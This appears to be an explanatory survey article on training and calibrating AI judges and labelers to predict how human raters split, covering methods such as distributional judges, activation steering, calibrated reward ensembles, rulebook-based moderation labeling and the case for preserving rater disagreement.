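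The researchers first had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user who is about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies then answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of those scores. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

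To see whether disagreement pointed to problems in the specification, the researchers had three AI judges read it and vote on whether each answer from five OpenAI models complied. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their answers disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where their answers were similar. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. For instance, some requests bring the instruction to assume good intentions into conflict with the limits on dangerous information.

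The judges also disagreed with one another. Pairs gave the same verdict on 68–77% of answers, and overall kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum to use at home that left out evolution and climate change, and the assistant provided one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The developer can settle this by saying whether an omission counts as inaccurate.

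Disagreement among models helps identify which rules to rewrite, but it doesn't by itself prove that a rule is faulty. For about 90% of the most divisive requests, at least one model passed the check. Models can also disagree because the rules permit several answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and complied with the specification, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected.

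### When every model leans the same way

A conflict between principles can stay hidden if all the models resolve it the same way. In the stress test, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals complied with the specification's rules on factual accuracy but conflicted with its instruction to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this conflict. More detailed principles may not help, since models can agree more than people do under a detailed constitution.

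The same problem affects moral questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's judgments of moral dilemmas with distributions from single models, persona prompts and panels of models. Models matched people well on dilemmas where most people agreed, but less well as agreement fell. A panel is therefore likely to be least accurate on the items people disagree about, which are the ones a developer most needs it for.

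Models may also give more similar reasons than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and models which moral principles lay behind their judgments. The leading commercial models agreed with one another on the principles more often than the human annotators did. On questions about duties, the overlap between people's and models' principles was 0.235, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Even when a panel of models reaches the same verdict as people, its reasons may leave out some of the considerations people had in mind.

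Some of these shared leanings have a consistent direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. The largest difference was on loyalty. The Grok and Meta models were exceptions in rating breaches of social norms at least as severely as people did, so using models from different companies may add some variety.

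If the same leaning carried over to item C, most models might put the user's own life first, whereas 60 of the 100 raters put the duty to a parent first. Suppose each of ten models chose the user's own life 95% of the time. All ten would agree about 60% of the time if their choices were independent, and more often if their choices were positively correlated. Ten randomly chosen raters would all agree only 0.6% of the time.

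A developer can therefore treat a split among the models as a reason to check the text or the instructions. But the developer should not take unanimity as evidence that people agree, because the models may all resolve a value conflict the same way. Finding those conflicts requires human votes on a sample of the unanimous items.

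## Labelers trained to predict how people would split

A developer who has human votes on a sample of items can also use them to train a labeler to predict how people would split on the rest. The labeler learns directly from human disagreement, instead of relying on how a model portrays other people or on differences between models.

### Aiming at the split instead of the winner

Suppose a share p of raters chose the first answer and the labeler predicts a share q. The cross-entropy loss is

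loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every vote minimises the same loss. On item C, this loss is lowest when q matches the human split of 0.6. Training on only the majority label pushes q towards 1.

| Predicted share for the first answer | Loss against the 60/40 split | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
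| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

A Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately and bases its prediction on the difference between the scores, but a labeler can take both answers as input together and directly predict the share of people who would prefer each one.

Even with this loss, a labeler's prediction of 0.6 for a new item can reflect its own uncertainty instead of a divided public. For example, if it can't distinguish items that split 95/5 from equally common items that split 25/75, its best prediction for both is the average, 0.6.

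### Retraining a judge on vote shares

Chen, Zhang and colleagues retrained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in this way in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They treated the probabilities of a judge's possible replies as its predicted shares. Their main loss was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human shares. Since that entropy doesn't depend on the prediction, the same q minimizes both losses.

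They added a smaller term that rewards the majority label, because it made training more stable. The best mixture weighted the human shares at 0.8 and the majority label at 0.2. On item C, that loss is lowest at q = 0.68, so the majority term makes the labeler somewhat too one-sided even with perfect training.

Their other addition deals with small panels. At each training step, the program searches for shares close to the observed ones that the current prediction fits worst, and trains on those instead. With two labels, the widest search they tried lets each share move by about 18 percentage points, slightly less than the standard error of a five-rater vote on an evenly divided item.

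The table gives the average KL divergence from human votes for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Lower values are better.

| Task | No training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Inference, MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Quality of summaries | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Chatbot preferences, MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Training on shares helped least, in relative terms, on chatbot preferences. Without the search for worst-case shares, it reduced the divergence on MT-Bench only from 0.833 to 0.831. One likely reason is that some MT-Bench pairs have a single human vote, so their observed split is 100/0, the same target as the majority label.

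Training the judge on vote shares did not make it worse at picking winners. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 63.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% after training on majority labels. GPT-4o matched it 68.5% of the time without either kind of training, but its divergence from the human votes was 2.48. A developer might therefore choose one judge to predict winners and another to predict splits.

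### Correcting a judge from outside and from inside

Developers often can't retrain a commercial judge, because they can see only its outputs. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead recalibrates the judge's scores, using a statistical model and human labels. NAPHA (Steindl and colleagues, 2026) corrects whole distributions. According to *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026), NAPHA passes a judge's verbalised distribution through a small neural network trained on human vote shares. It has separate networks for distributions with low, medium and high entropy, so it can correct confident and uncertain predictions differently.

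If the judge outputs 95% for item A and 75% for item C, NAPHA can learn to turn the 75% into 60%. But like temperature scaling, it can't tell the two items apart if the judge gives both the same output.

Human-Residual Steering, or HRS, gets around this limit by using information inside the judge. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. HRS adds a correction to the hidden state at one layer and lets the later layers run as usual:

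new state = old state + α(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈)

The eight v's are directions that HRS learns in training, and α sets the overall size of the correction. The a's determine how far to move along each direction for a particular item. A simple formula calculates them from the hidden state and the judge's original probabilities, so two items with the same verdict can get different corrections. For unordered labels, HRS learns by minimising cross-entropy. For ratings on a scale, it uses a loss that also accounts for order, so predicting a 1 when a rater chose 5 gives a higher loss than predicting a 4.

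Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on 14 benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They wrote their own versions of NAPHA and of the retraining method because neither had public code. They also included Dirichlet calibration, a single formula that rescales and shifts the logarithms of the judge's probabilities. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from human labels, which ranges from 0 to about 0.83 in their version.

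| Method | Average of 14 benchmarks | Preferences between code answers | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without correction | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.371 |
| NAPHA, better of two versions | 0.396 | 0.582 | 0.221 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.576 | 0.214 |
| HRS | 0.352 | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Retraining on shares | 0.338 | 0.519 | 0.184 |

ChaosNLI's results are the easiest to interpret because each test item has 100 human labels. On a two-way item where people split 60/40, a judge that predicted about 99/1 would have a distance of 0.371. The distance for Dirichlet calibration corresponds to a prediction of about 86/14, compared with 85/15 for HRS and 83/17 for retraining. Most of the improvement evidently comes from correcting the judge's general overconfidence, and a simple formula does this almost as well as the more elaborate methods. The other benchmarks mostly have three to five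 raters per item, so part of the remaining distance there is sampling error.

NAPHA's result may understate its ability. Lyu and colleagues gave it the judge's token probabilities, but its designers used verbalised distributions, which worked better in Ni and colleagues' tests.

HRS requires access to the judge's hidden states. On one large benchmark, it trained at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for retraining. When the researchers calculated corrections from each test item's own human ratings, the average distance fell to 0.179, so the judge can produce much better distributions than HRS gets from it. The difficulty is predicting the right correction for an item without human ratings.

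A labeler can also achieve a small distance without identifying which items divide people, as the small models that Ni and colleagues trained on chatbot preferences did. A developer should therefore check the variance correlation as well before relying on any of these labelers.

### Learning from explanations

Asking raters to explain their labels can provide more information from each rater. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who compared small panels with 100 raters on MNLI items, also gave language models labels and explanations from a few linguists for each item and had the models estimate how the larger group split. The explanations brought the estimates closer to the actual split. However, estimates that were about equally close led to quite different results when the researchers used them to train smaller models.

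This method gets more information from a small panel but doesn't replace it. Each new item still needs a few people to write explanations, which takes longer than choosing a label. The method is better suited to a developer who wants a good estimate for a few hundred important items than to one who needs labels for a million.

Chen, Hong and colleagues also trained models to imitate the individual raters whose habits they had studied. They trained a separate set of added parameters for each of the four raters, using that rater's labels and explanations. In a second stage, they paired the rater's response to a text with another rater's response to the same text, and trained the model to prefer the first. They treated the other response as less typical of that rater, not as wrong.

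Prompting a model with a rater's past annotations gave limited and unstable results. Training on the annotations worked better, and the second stage made groups of outputs easier to recognise as a particular rater's. But in the inference dataset, the two responses in each pair had the same label, so this stage mainly taught differences in reasoning and style. It was not designed to improve the predicted labels, which determine the predicted split.

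Four imitated raters are also a very small panel, so their vote can only change in steps of 25 percentage points. Their explanations might be more useful than their votes, because a predicted share can't distinguish item B from item C. If the imitated raters gave two readings of "Mercury", or two views of family duty, a developer could see which kind of disagreement to expect.

### Several reward models that vote like people

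Even if a labeler correctly predicts a 60/40 split on item C, later training can turn that small lead into a 98/2 split in the assistant's answers. The sets of reward models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* are meant to prevent this.

Halpern and colleagues define success by how closely a set of reward models matches the split among people. For each pair of answers, they compare the share of models that prefer the first answer with the share of people who do. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these shares is at most ε on average. The models can have unequal weights, in which case the share of models is a weighted share.

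They prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough. In a simple version of the reasoning, each of k reward models copies one randomly chosen rater. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Unlike a panel of 25 real raters, the reward models could keep labeling new pairs at little cost.

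The proof shows that such a set exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximately calibrated set one reward model at a time, training each new model on the mismatch that remains after the earlier ones.

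Because the method works without a record of who cast each vote, it can't identify which people belong to each group. Suppose 60% of people choose the duty to a parent on item C, and 60% choose the more formal of two letters on another item. The share who made both choices could be anywhere from 20% to 60% without changing those totals. A reward model in the set may therefore combine opinions that few people hold together, and a developer can't assume that one of the reward models represents the views of people in country Y.

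Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the set approximately calibrated. This gives some protection against extreme behaviour, but a small group that consistently dissents for good reasons would also look extreme by this measure.

### New questions, topics, groups and dates

A trained labeler saves money only if it works on items that people have not labeled. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 1,506 US survey questions. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions, with cross-entropy against people's answers as the loss. Jo then measured the remaining error as Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move between ordered options to match the human distribution.

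| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen using the human answers | 0.11 |
| Trained model, questions seen in training | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on familiar ones, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But adjusting a single temperature setting produced more than half of the improvement, which again suggests that much of the gain came from making the model less confident in general.

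Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, politics or the environment, and tested it on seven others. Training improved on the original model for almost every combination of training and test topics. The largest gains came when the two topics were closely related. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. Some of these gains may also reflect the model's lower confidence, because the comparison was with the original model, not one with an adjusted temperature.

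Lyu and colleagues ran a harsher test by training on one rating benchmark and applying the result to another. Dirichlet calibration kept about 60% of the improvement over the uncorrected judge that it achieves when trained on the target benchmark, while retraining kept 48% and HRS kept 39%. Raters use the scale differently from one benchmark to another, so a labeler trained on one can be quite wrong about how often people give top marks on another.

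Neither study tested new groups of people. The loss trains a labeler to predict the votes of the people in its training data, so a labeler trained only in country X should learn to predict something like 85/15 for item C. That prediction would misrepresent opinion in country Y, where the split is 35/65, even if the labeler had perfect scores in X. Adding the country's name to the prompt would help only if the model had already learned how Y differs or had some votes from Y to learn from.

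The same problem arises over time. Jo compared topics using surveys mostly from 2016 to 2019 to limit the effect of changing opinions, so the results don't show how quickly a labeler goes out of date. Public views on topics like AI could change a good deal within a few years, but views on whether a summary is fluent probably wouldn't.

Training can also damage other abilities. After training on the survey questions, Jo's model became less accurate on almost all of the 15 subjects taken from a general-knowledge test. Training a labeler this way could therefore improve it on item C but make it worse on item A. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* instead improved the model's test accuracy, but the model then told jokes without punchlines. A labeler doesn't need to tell jokes, but these side effects were hard to predict, and larger models may behave differently.

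### How many human labels the method needs

Using these labelers is somewhat circular, because developers use AI labels to avoid paying many raters, yet every method here needs human labels for training and testing. How serious this objection is depends on whether the human labels are for training or testing.

A labeler can learn to predict vote shares without many votes per item. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the vote share p, so using a single vote, recorded as 1 or 0, in place of p gives the correct loss on average. A developer with money for 5,000 votes could train on 5,000 items with one vote each instead of 1,000 items with five. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides one training method for items with known vote shares and another for items with sparse binary labels.

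Checking is harder. If v is a single vote, recorded as 1 or 0, then on average

(q − v)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the labeler's error, and the second is the disagreement among people. One vote per item is enough to tell which of two labelers is better, because the second term is the same for both, but not to measure either labeler's error. With independent votes v₁ and v₂ from two raters, the average of (q − v₁)(q − v₂) equals (q − p)², so two votes per item are enough to estimate the average error.

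The estimate still takes a large sample. On 1,000 items like C, its standard error is about 0.008. A typical error of 20 percentage points (0.04 when squared) would be obvious, but one of 10 points (0.01 when squared) would be hard to tell from zero. Detecting a 10-point error reliably would take at least 2,500 items and 5,000 votes, and checking each country separately would multiply those numbers.

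The studies used these amounts of human data:

| Method | Human data for learning | People needed on each new item |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on shares | 8,000 items with five labels for each inference dataset; about 4,100 rated summary items | None |
| NAPHA and HRS, in the 14-benchmark comparison | 216 to 17,986 items per benchmark, mostly with three to five labels | None |
| Estimating a split from explanations | Existing language models, without training on vote shares | A few, who also explain their labels |
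| Imitating individual raters | Four raters' labels and explanations, from a 500-item inference dataset and a second dataset on paraphrases | None |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of raters on each side of every training pair | None |
| Jo's survey model | Population answers to about 1,050 questions | None |

A labeler that needs no human ratings on new items saves more ratings the more it is used. The HelpSteer2 benchmark in the HRS study has 23,652 answers with an average of 3.4 ratings each, or about 80,000 ratings for training, validation and testing together. If a developer then needed predictions for 100,000 similar answers, collecting as many ratings per answer from people would take another 340,000 ratings. For only 10,000 more answers, asking people directly would take about 34,000 ratings, fewer than the 80,000 already collected for the labeler.

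A simpler correction can work with fewer labels. On three benchmarks, Dirichlet calibration with 100 training items (300 to 500 human labels) came within 0.011 of its score with all the training data. HRS and retraining also did fairly well with 100 training items, but they used the full validation sets too, which on a sentiment benchmark contained 3,707 items with five labels each.

Human labels can also supplement a trained labeler when a developer wants an average for a whole dataset. Lyu and colleagues combined HRS predictions with human ratings on 10% of the items in two benchmarks. Matching the precision of the resulting estimates with human ratings alone would have taken 38 to 39% more ratings. This gain is useful but modest, and training HRS had already used thousands of labeled items.

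More training data improves predictions for particular items. On the sentiment benchmark, raising the number of training items from 100 to 1,000 lowered the retrained judge's error score from 0.510 to 0.451, while the score for Dirichlet calibration fell only from 0.501 to 0.491. A few hundred votes can therefore make an AI labeler less overconfident, but it needs thousands of votes to learn which texts divide people.

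## When one consistent label is better, and what disagreement is useful for

Capturing disagreement among raters can take thousands of votes, and a developer might be better off with labels that don't contain it. The case for a single consistent labeler assumes that some of the spread in human labels comes from misreading, that written principles should apply to everyone in the same way, and that consistent labels train better models.

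Some disagreement does come from misreading, since raters in the VariErr study withdrew about 15% of their own labels. But how much depends on the task. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive labeling, which asks raters for their own beliefs, from prescriptive labeling, which asks them to apply a belief that somebody else has specified. A rater who goes by their own opinion makes a mistake if the task is to decide whether a message breaks a written rule, but does what the developer asked if the task is to say which answer they prefer.

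### Three people and three models with the same rulebook

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) argues for consistency in prescriptive labeling. Berlin and Swanda label conversations for content moderation at Cisco. For each category of harm, they wrote a "constitution", a rulebook with required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long.

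Human raters and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same rulebooks to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often each group of three disagreed on whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

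The difference is large only for non-violent crime. For harassment, it is about two conversations. When three raters split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so on non-violent crime an average pair of people disagreed about 20% of the time and an average pair of models about 6%. If a website used these labels to decide what to remove, its decisions would depend much more on who was reviewing with human reviewers than with models.

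Two mistakes recurred in the 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Some raters filed a conversation only under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when it also counted as non-violent crime. Others reacted to alarming content without following the decision steps, for example by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target.

This is good evidence that people struggle to apply a 300-line document, but some of the gap may come from the format of the task. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so they could not make the filing mistake. Asking people about one category at a time might remove many of those errors without replacing the human raters. Agreement among models also doesn't show that they are right, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

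More detailed rules made the models more consistent. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a paragraph-length definition, and in 0.4 when given the full rulebook. The smallest GPT-5.4 model improved less and tended to flag harmful keywords without applying the exceptions. No people labeled these conversations, so the result shows only that the models agreed more with each other.

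### Whether a uniform rule settles a dispute

Berlin and Swanda's team had to reconcile the public definition, the human raters' workbook and the instructions in the software before they could write the harassment rulebook. These conflicted on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated each conflict and wrote down a ruling for each.

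A ruling like that settles what the company will do, but it gives someone who considers such criticism harassment no new reason to change their mind. The labels become consistent because they now record the company's answer. That is often appropriate, since a moderation system has to either remove a message or leave it up, and users benefit from knowing the rule in advance. But the company should not cite the agreement among its labels as evidence that the public agrees with it.

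The same distinction applies to item C. A developer could write a rule that the duty to a parent comes first, and an AI labeler could apply it perfectly, but 40 of the 100 raters would still prefer the other answer. The developer could instead write a rule that, on family dilemmas, the better answer describes both obligations and leaves the decision to the user. The labeler could apply this rule just as consistently, and the assistant would not have to take a side. Consistent labels can therefore represent several views, as long as the rule covers how to handle disagreement.

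Even a long rulebook leaves some disputes open. On the ChatGPT conversations, the three leading models still disagreed on 191 labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. In some, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for educational material, and each model cited a different part of the rulebook. A person could decide these cases only by judging for themselves how suspicious to be of the user.

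### Do consistent labels train better models?

AlpacaFarm offers some support for the third premise. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt trained a better assistant than noisier simulated labels did, although crowdworkers' labels did better still. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the premise with real ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five model responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated every response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

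Each response had about three raters, and on average they gave different scores 85% of the time. Even a small difference, such as "agree" versus "strongly agree", counts as disagreement here.

The researchers trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on preference data without a separate reward model. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each trained model with its original version. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, with more negative scores meaning less toxic answers.

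| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating, which seriously undermines the claim that cleaner labels always train better models. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings (second row) worked about as well as keeping them all, and an average doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1, 1 and 5 round to the same score as three ratings of 2. The benefit may therefore come mostly from using all the raters' information, including how strongly they felt, and less from showing the model that they disagreed.

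The result for full agreement is also hard to interpret. Only about 15% of the responses, or roughly 260 of the 1,761, had unanimous ratings. Unless the researchers gave every version the same amount of data, the model trained on unanimous ratings may have improved little because it had few examples to learn from. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging the ratings worked better than using the first rater's, since both methods give one label per response.

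### Which raters, and who scores the result

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant but smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every toxicity rating and taking the majority.

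The groups had also rated the original responses differently. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the regression results in the extended version show that the 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of toxicity, an otherwise similar man would have a chance of about 45%. Black participants were more likely than White participants to call a response emotionally aware, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to do so.

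These results don't show that liberal or White raters provide better training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models on emotional awareness by a single standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The researchers checked its scores against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but two people cannot represent all the groups in the study.

The prompts covered one subject, the participants came from two Western countries, and conservatives, older people and gender minorities were underrepresented. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. The study shows that which raters a developer chooses and how it combines their votes can change a model's behaviour, but it didn't test whether people in the minority were happier with the model trained on every rating.

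### Putting disagreement to use

Most practical uses of disagreement depend on its cause. When a request is ambiguous, as in item B, the assistant can ask whether the user means the planet or the metal. If the raters' 55/45 split matches how often users mean each one, an assistant that guesses the planet will be wrong 45% of the time. Asking is worthwhile if the extra question inconveniences the user less than 45% as much as a wrong answer would. If 95% of users meant the planet, that threshold would fall to 5%, and the assistant should usually just answer. Raters may guess badly at what users mean, so a developer should check the estimate against users' replies.

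When people disagree about the substance of an answer, the assistant can present several views. For example, MultiPref includes a pair of answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. Raters disagreed about whether the better answer was the one that said no or the one that called it an open question. A developer who knew about the split could reward the answer that explains the dispute. The same policy would be wrong for item A, where giving equal space to 1989 and 1991 would mislead the user.

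Pairs of answers that raters disagree on because of style might deserve less weight in training. Suppose a reward model's only input is which answer is longer. Raters preferred the longer answer in 50 of the 100 pairs they agreed on, and a majority preferred it in 70 of 100 disputed pairs. With equal weights, the longer answer wins 60% of the time and gets a score advantage of ln(120/80), or about 0.405. If each disputed pair counts for only a fifth as much, the advantage falls to ln(64/56), or about 0.13.

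Lower weights are less suitable for item C. If the developer keeps the majority label, a lower weight reduces the pair's influence relative to other pairs but still trains the model towards the majority's choice. A weight of zero removes that influence, and the assistant then relies on what it learned elsewhere, which may also favour one side. Training on the 60/40 split avoids both problems in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs from training or treating them specially, but they did not test whether doing so produces a better assistant.

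They tested a way to find disputed items in a benchmark and used it to pick out the 50 most divisive WildBench prompts. For each answer to a prompt, they multiplied the predicted probability that a rater would give it a 1 by the predicted probability that a rater would give it a 5. They then averaged the results for each prompt over answers from the five highest-ranked assistants.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks include only prompts on which people largely agree. This would stop an AI judge from penalising an assistant for following a reasonable policy, such as refusing any request that some users think it should refuse. But the benchmark would no longer measure how the assistant handles contested requests. A developer could use the removed prompts to test separately whether the assistant follows its stated policy.

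### When a judge should defer to people

A developer can also send difficult items to people, but a split vote is not always a good reason to collect more votes. Suppose 100 raters have split 60/40 on item C, while nobody has labeled a new item and an AI judge guesses that people would split 80/20 on it. Another vote on item C would teach the developer almost nothing, whereas the guess about the new item might be badly wrong. Ranking items by entropy would still send item C to people first, because its entropy is 0.97 bits and the new item's is 0.72.

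Lail tested this reasoning on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. A GPT-5.6 model predicted how people would label each item, and a statistical model combined those predictions with zero to ten human labels per item. Lail then chose a tenth of the items to send for more labels. Choosing the items where the system's estimate of the label split was least certain removed 15.0 units of total prediction error, compared with 8.2 for choosing the items with the highest entropy.

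Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3 units, so the more elaborate method had no clear advantage. On these items, the statistical model gave nearly all of the judge's predictions the same weight, equal to about five human labels each. Lail's method might do better on a dataset where the judge is much more accurate on some subjects than others. The judge's confidence scores didn't help, because they averaged above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were often poor.

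In research on learning to defer, a model chooses between acting and handing a case to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that these methods usually include an explicit estimate of how well the expert performs. This makes sense for a medical diagnosis, where the expert can be right or wrong. On item C, a judge that always chose the first answer would match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one random rater would match another only 52% of the time. A system that aimed to match people's votes would therefore never defer to a single rater on this item, even though many people would want a human to decide it.

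People should be involved on item C because somebody has to choose a policy and answer for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends leaving open-ended decisions about values to accountable experts and giving models narrow tasks that people can check. A person could decide that answers to family dilemmas should mention both obligations, and a model could then check whether each answer does. The paper also recommends showing experts how a criterion would affect real cases before they commit to it. For item C, that could include how many people in each country the policy would overrule.

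Experts can also establish which judgments a model is fit to make. In a case study on advice for rice growers in Japan, *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), AI judges scored explanations 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than experts did on every criterion. Their scores were useless as absolute measures of quality, but the AI panel's average identified, to within one round of revision, when experts rated the explanations highest. The worst judge was the model that had written the advice. The researchers needed the experts' ratings to learn which AI judges were reliable and for which judgments.

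### Disagreement as an end in itself

All of these uses treat disagreement as a means to a better decision or a better assistant. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue that developers should preserve disagreement even when it does not improve performance. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. They see this view of disagreement as the next step after treating it as noise and then as a signal, and want it to become a basic principle of dataset design.

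Their main reason is that assistants now advise a great many people and can influence those people's decisions and political beliefs. A dataset that reduces everyone's votes to one label therefore risks narrowing the views an assistant passes on. They want developers to recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, to release individual votes, and to collect ratings and written judgments as well as forced choices.

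Much of this argument concerns consequences such as political polarisation and loss of public trust, so it supports disagreement more clearly as a means to a healthier society than as an end in itself. A more direct argument would be that when a developer asks people for their judgment and uses it to shape a system that will advise others, those people have a claim to be counted. They would have that claim even if the model trained on their votes performed no better.

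Not every minority view should shape a model. Xu, Santosh and Plank exclude plain errors, such as misread instructions and wrong clicks, but admit that researchers cannot yet reliably separate error from real disagreement. A rater can also sincerely prefer an answer that demeans an ethnic group. That preference is real human variation, but few people would want an assistant to express it in proportion to its popularity.

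The size of a minority doesn't determine whether it deserves influence. On one item, five raters in 100 might get a date wrong, while on another, five might be the only ones to recognise a coded threat. A developer has to look at the raters' reasons, and somebody has to judge them, which again raises the question of whose principles the developer applies.

Xu, Santosh and Plank offer a partial answer by comparing labeling to a divided court. The majority's ruling is binding, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can consult. A developer can likewise record a minority's votes and reasons without letting them determine what the assistant does. The case for keeping a record is therefore much stronger than the case for letting every view influence the model.

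Preserving disagreement costs money, mostly for collecting extra votes and explanations. Keeping votes a developer has already paid for costs very little. If the developer later decides that its rule on family duty was wrong, it can retrain using the 40 raters' votes on item C. If it had kept only the majority label, it would have to ask all the raters again.
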